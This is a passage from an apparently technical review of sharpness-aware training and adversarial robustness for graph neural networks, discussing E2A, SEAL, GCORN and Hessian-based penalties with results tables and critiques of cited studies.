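The theory linking this radius to SAM is weak. It sets the largest loss increase from perturbing the weights equal to the largest from perturbing the input, which gives a conversion between the two perturbation sizes. It does not show that flattening the loss with respect to the weights also flattens it with respect to the input. Qiu and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the radius always falls as the energy, −log Σ exp(logits), rises. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the radius unchanged.

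The E2A method trains a generator to imitate the network's internal representations of graphs, pushes the generated representations towards higher energy, and fine-tunes the network on the results. It does not perturb the weights, so it is closer to adversarial training on features than to SAM. On Motif, a synthetic dataset, accuracy on graphs of unfamiliar sizes rose from 53.46% to 77.96%. On HIV, a molecule dataset, ROC-AUC on unfamiliar molecular structures rose from 69.55% to 73.31%. Performance on familiar graphs hardly changed. Training took between 14% and 72% longer, depending mainly on the number of steps.

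The comparison with a SAM-style baseline is unusable. The baseline's three listed scores on familiar graphs (53.46, 63.86 and 69.55) almost exactly match those of ordinary training on unfamiliar graphs (53.46, 63.80 and 69.55), which suggests a copying error.

*Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies SAM to federated learning, in which organisations that cannot share their data train separate copies of a network and a server averages the weights. Each copy may overfit its own data. The method, SEAL, trains each copy with a form of SAM that scales the perturbation to the size of each weight, and adds a penalty that makes the learned features less correlated. The table shows accuracy for ten participants whose data had very different mixes of classes.

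| Dataset | Standard averaging | SAM only | SAM and decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI-1 (molecules) | 61.02% | 64.42% | 65.53% |
| PROTEINS | 63.13% | 63.77% | 67.20% |
| COLLAB (researchers) | 64.42% | 68.87% | 70.69% |
| IMDB-BINARY (films) | 57.64% | 60.12% | 63.10% |

SAM alone gained 2.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 when every participant had the same mix of classes. This fits the idea that flat minima help most when local data are unrepresentative. A training round took 1.3 to 2.2 times as long with SEAL as with standard averaging. Neither this study nor the one by Qiu and colleagues involves an attacker.

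### Bounding the slope, and the missing input Hessian

For robustness to attacks, limiting the network's slope has given larger gains than flattening its weights. Abbahaddou and colleagues bound the probability that a random feature change of size at most ε alters a GCN's output by more than σ. One version of the bound is

‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_L‖ · ε·w / σ,

where each norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of that layer's weights. The number w measures how many paths messages can take through the graph, so attacks on features should be more effective in dense graphs. The bound uses only first-order sensitivity and contains no Hessian.

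Their network, GCORN, keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, meaning that they hardly stretch any input. In its simplest form, each forward pass repeats the correction

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

For a single weight of 0.8, this gives 0.944 and then 0.995. The connection to the bound is loose, because the norm used in the bound can still be 8 for an orthonormal matrix with 64 columns.

The table shows accuracy after PGD changed the features, which Abbahaddou and colleagues had normalised to let them vary continuously. Parseval regularisation is an older way to encourage orthonormal weights.

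| Dataset | GCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| CiteSeer | 52.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| PubMed | 66.1% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| ogbn-arXiv | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |

GCORN gained 17 points on Cora but less than one on ogbn-arXiv, where the attack had little effect on any of these networks. It also helped against changes to the edges, raising accuracy on Cora from 73.0% to 77.3% under Metattack with a 10% budget. WT-AWP gained only 0.4 points there at a 5% budget. The two studies used different training setups, so only the rough sizes of the gains are comparable. On PubMed, GCORN reached 71.8% accuracy under Metattack, well below the 84.8% of GNNGuard, a defence built for attacks on edges.

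These graph methods perturb weights or features, add noise, or limit slopes. None penalises the Hessian of the loss with respect to the features or edges, and Ju and colleagues control only the Hessian with respect to the weights. An exact penalty would be even less practical for graphs than for images. Pubmed has 19,717 nodes with 500 features each, so the Hessian with respect to its features would have about 97 trillion entries.

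A CURE-style penalty on the node features would need only two gradients, each computed over the whole graph. For edges, the natural finite difference is the change in the gradient when one edge is added or removed, which is a step of 1. This would compare two real graphs instead of relying on curvature at a single point in the continuous relaxation. Choosing which edges to test would be harder, since Pubmed has about 194 million pairs of nodes.
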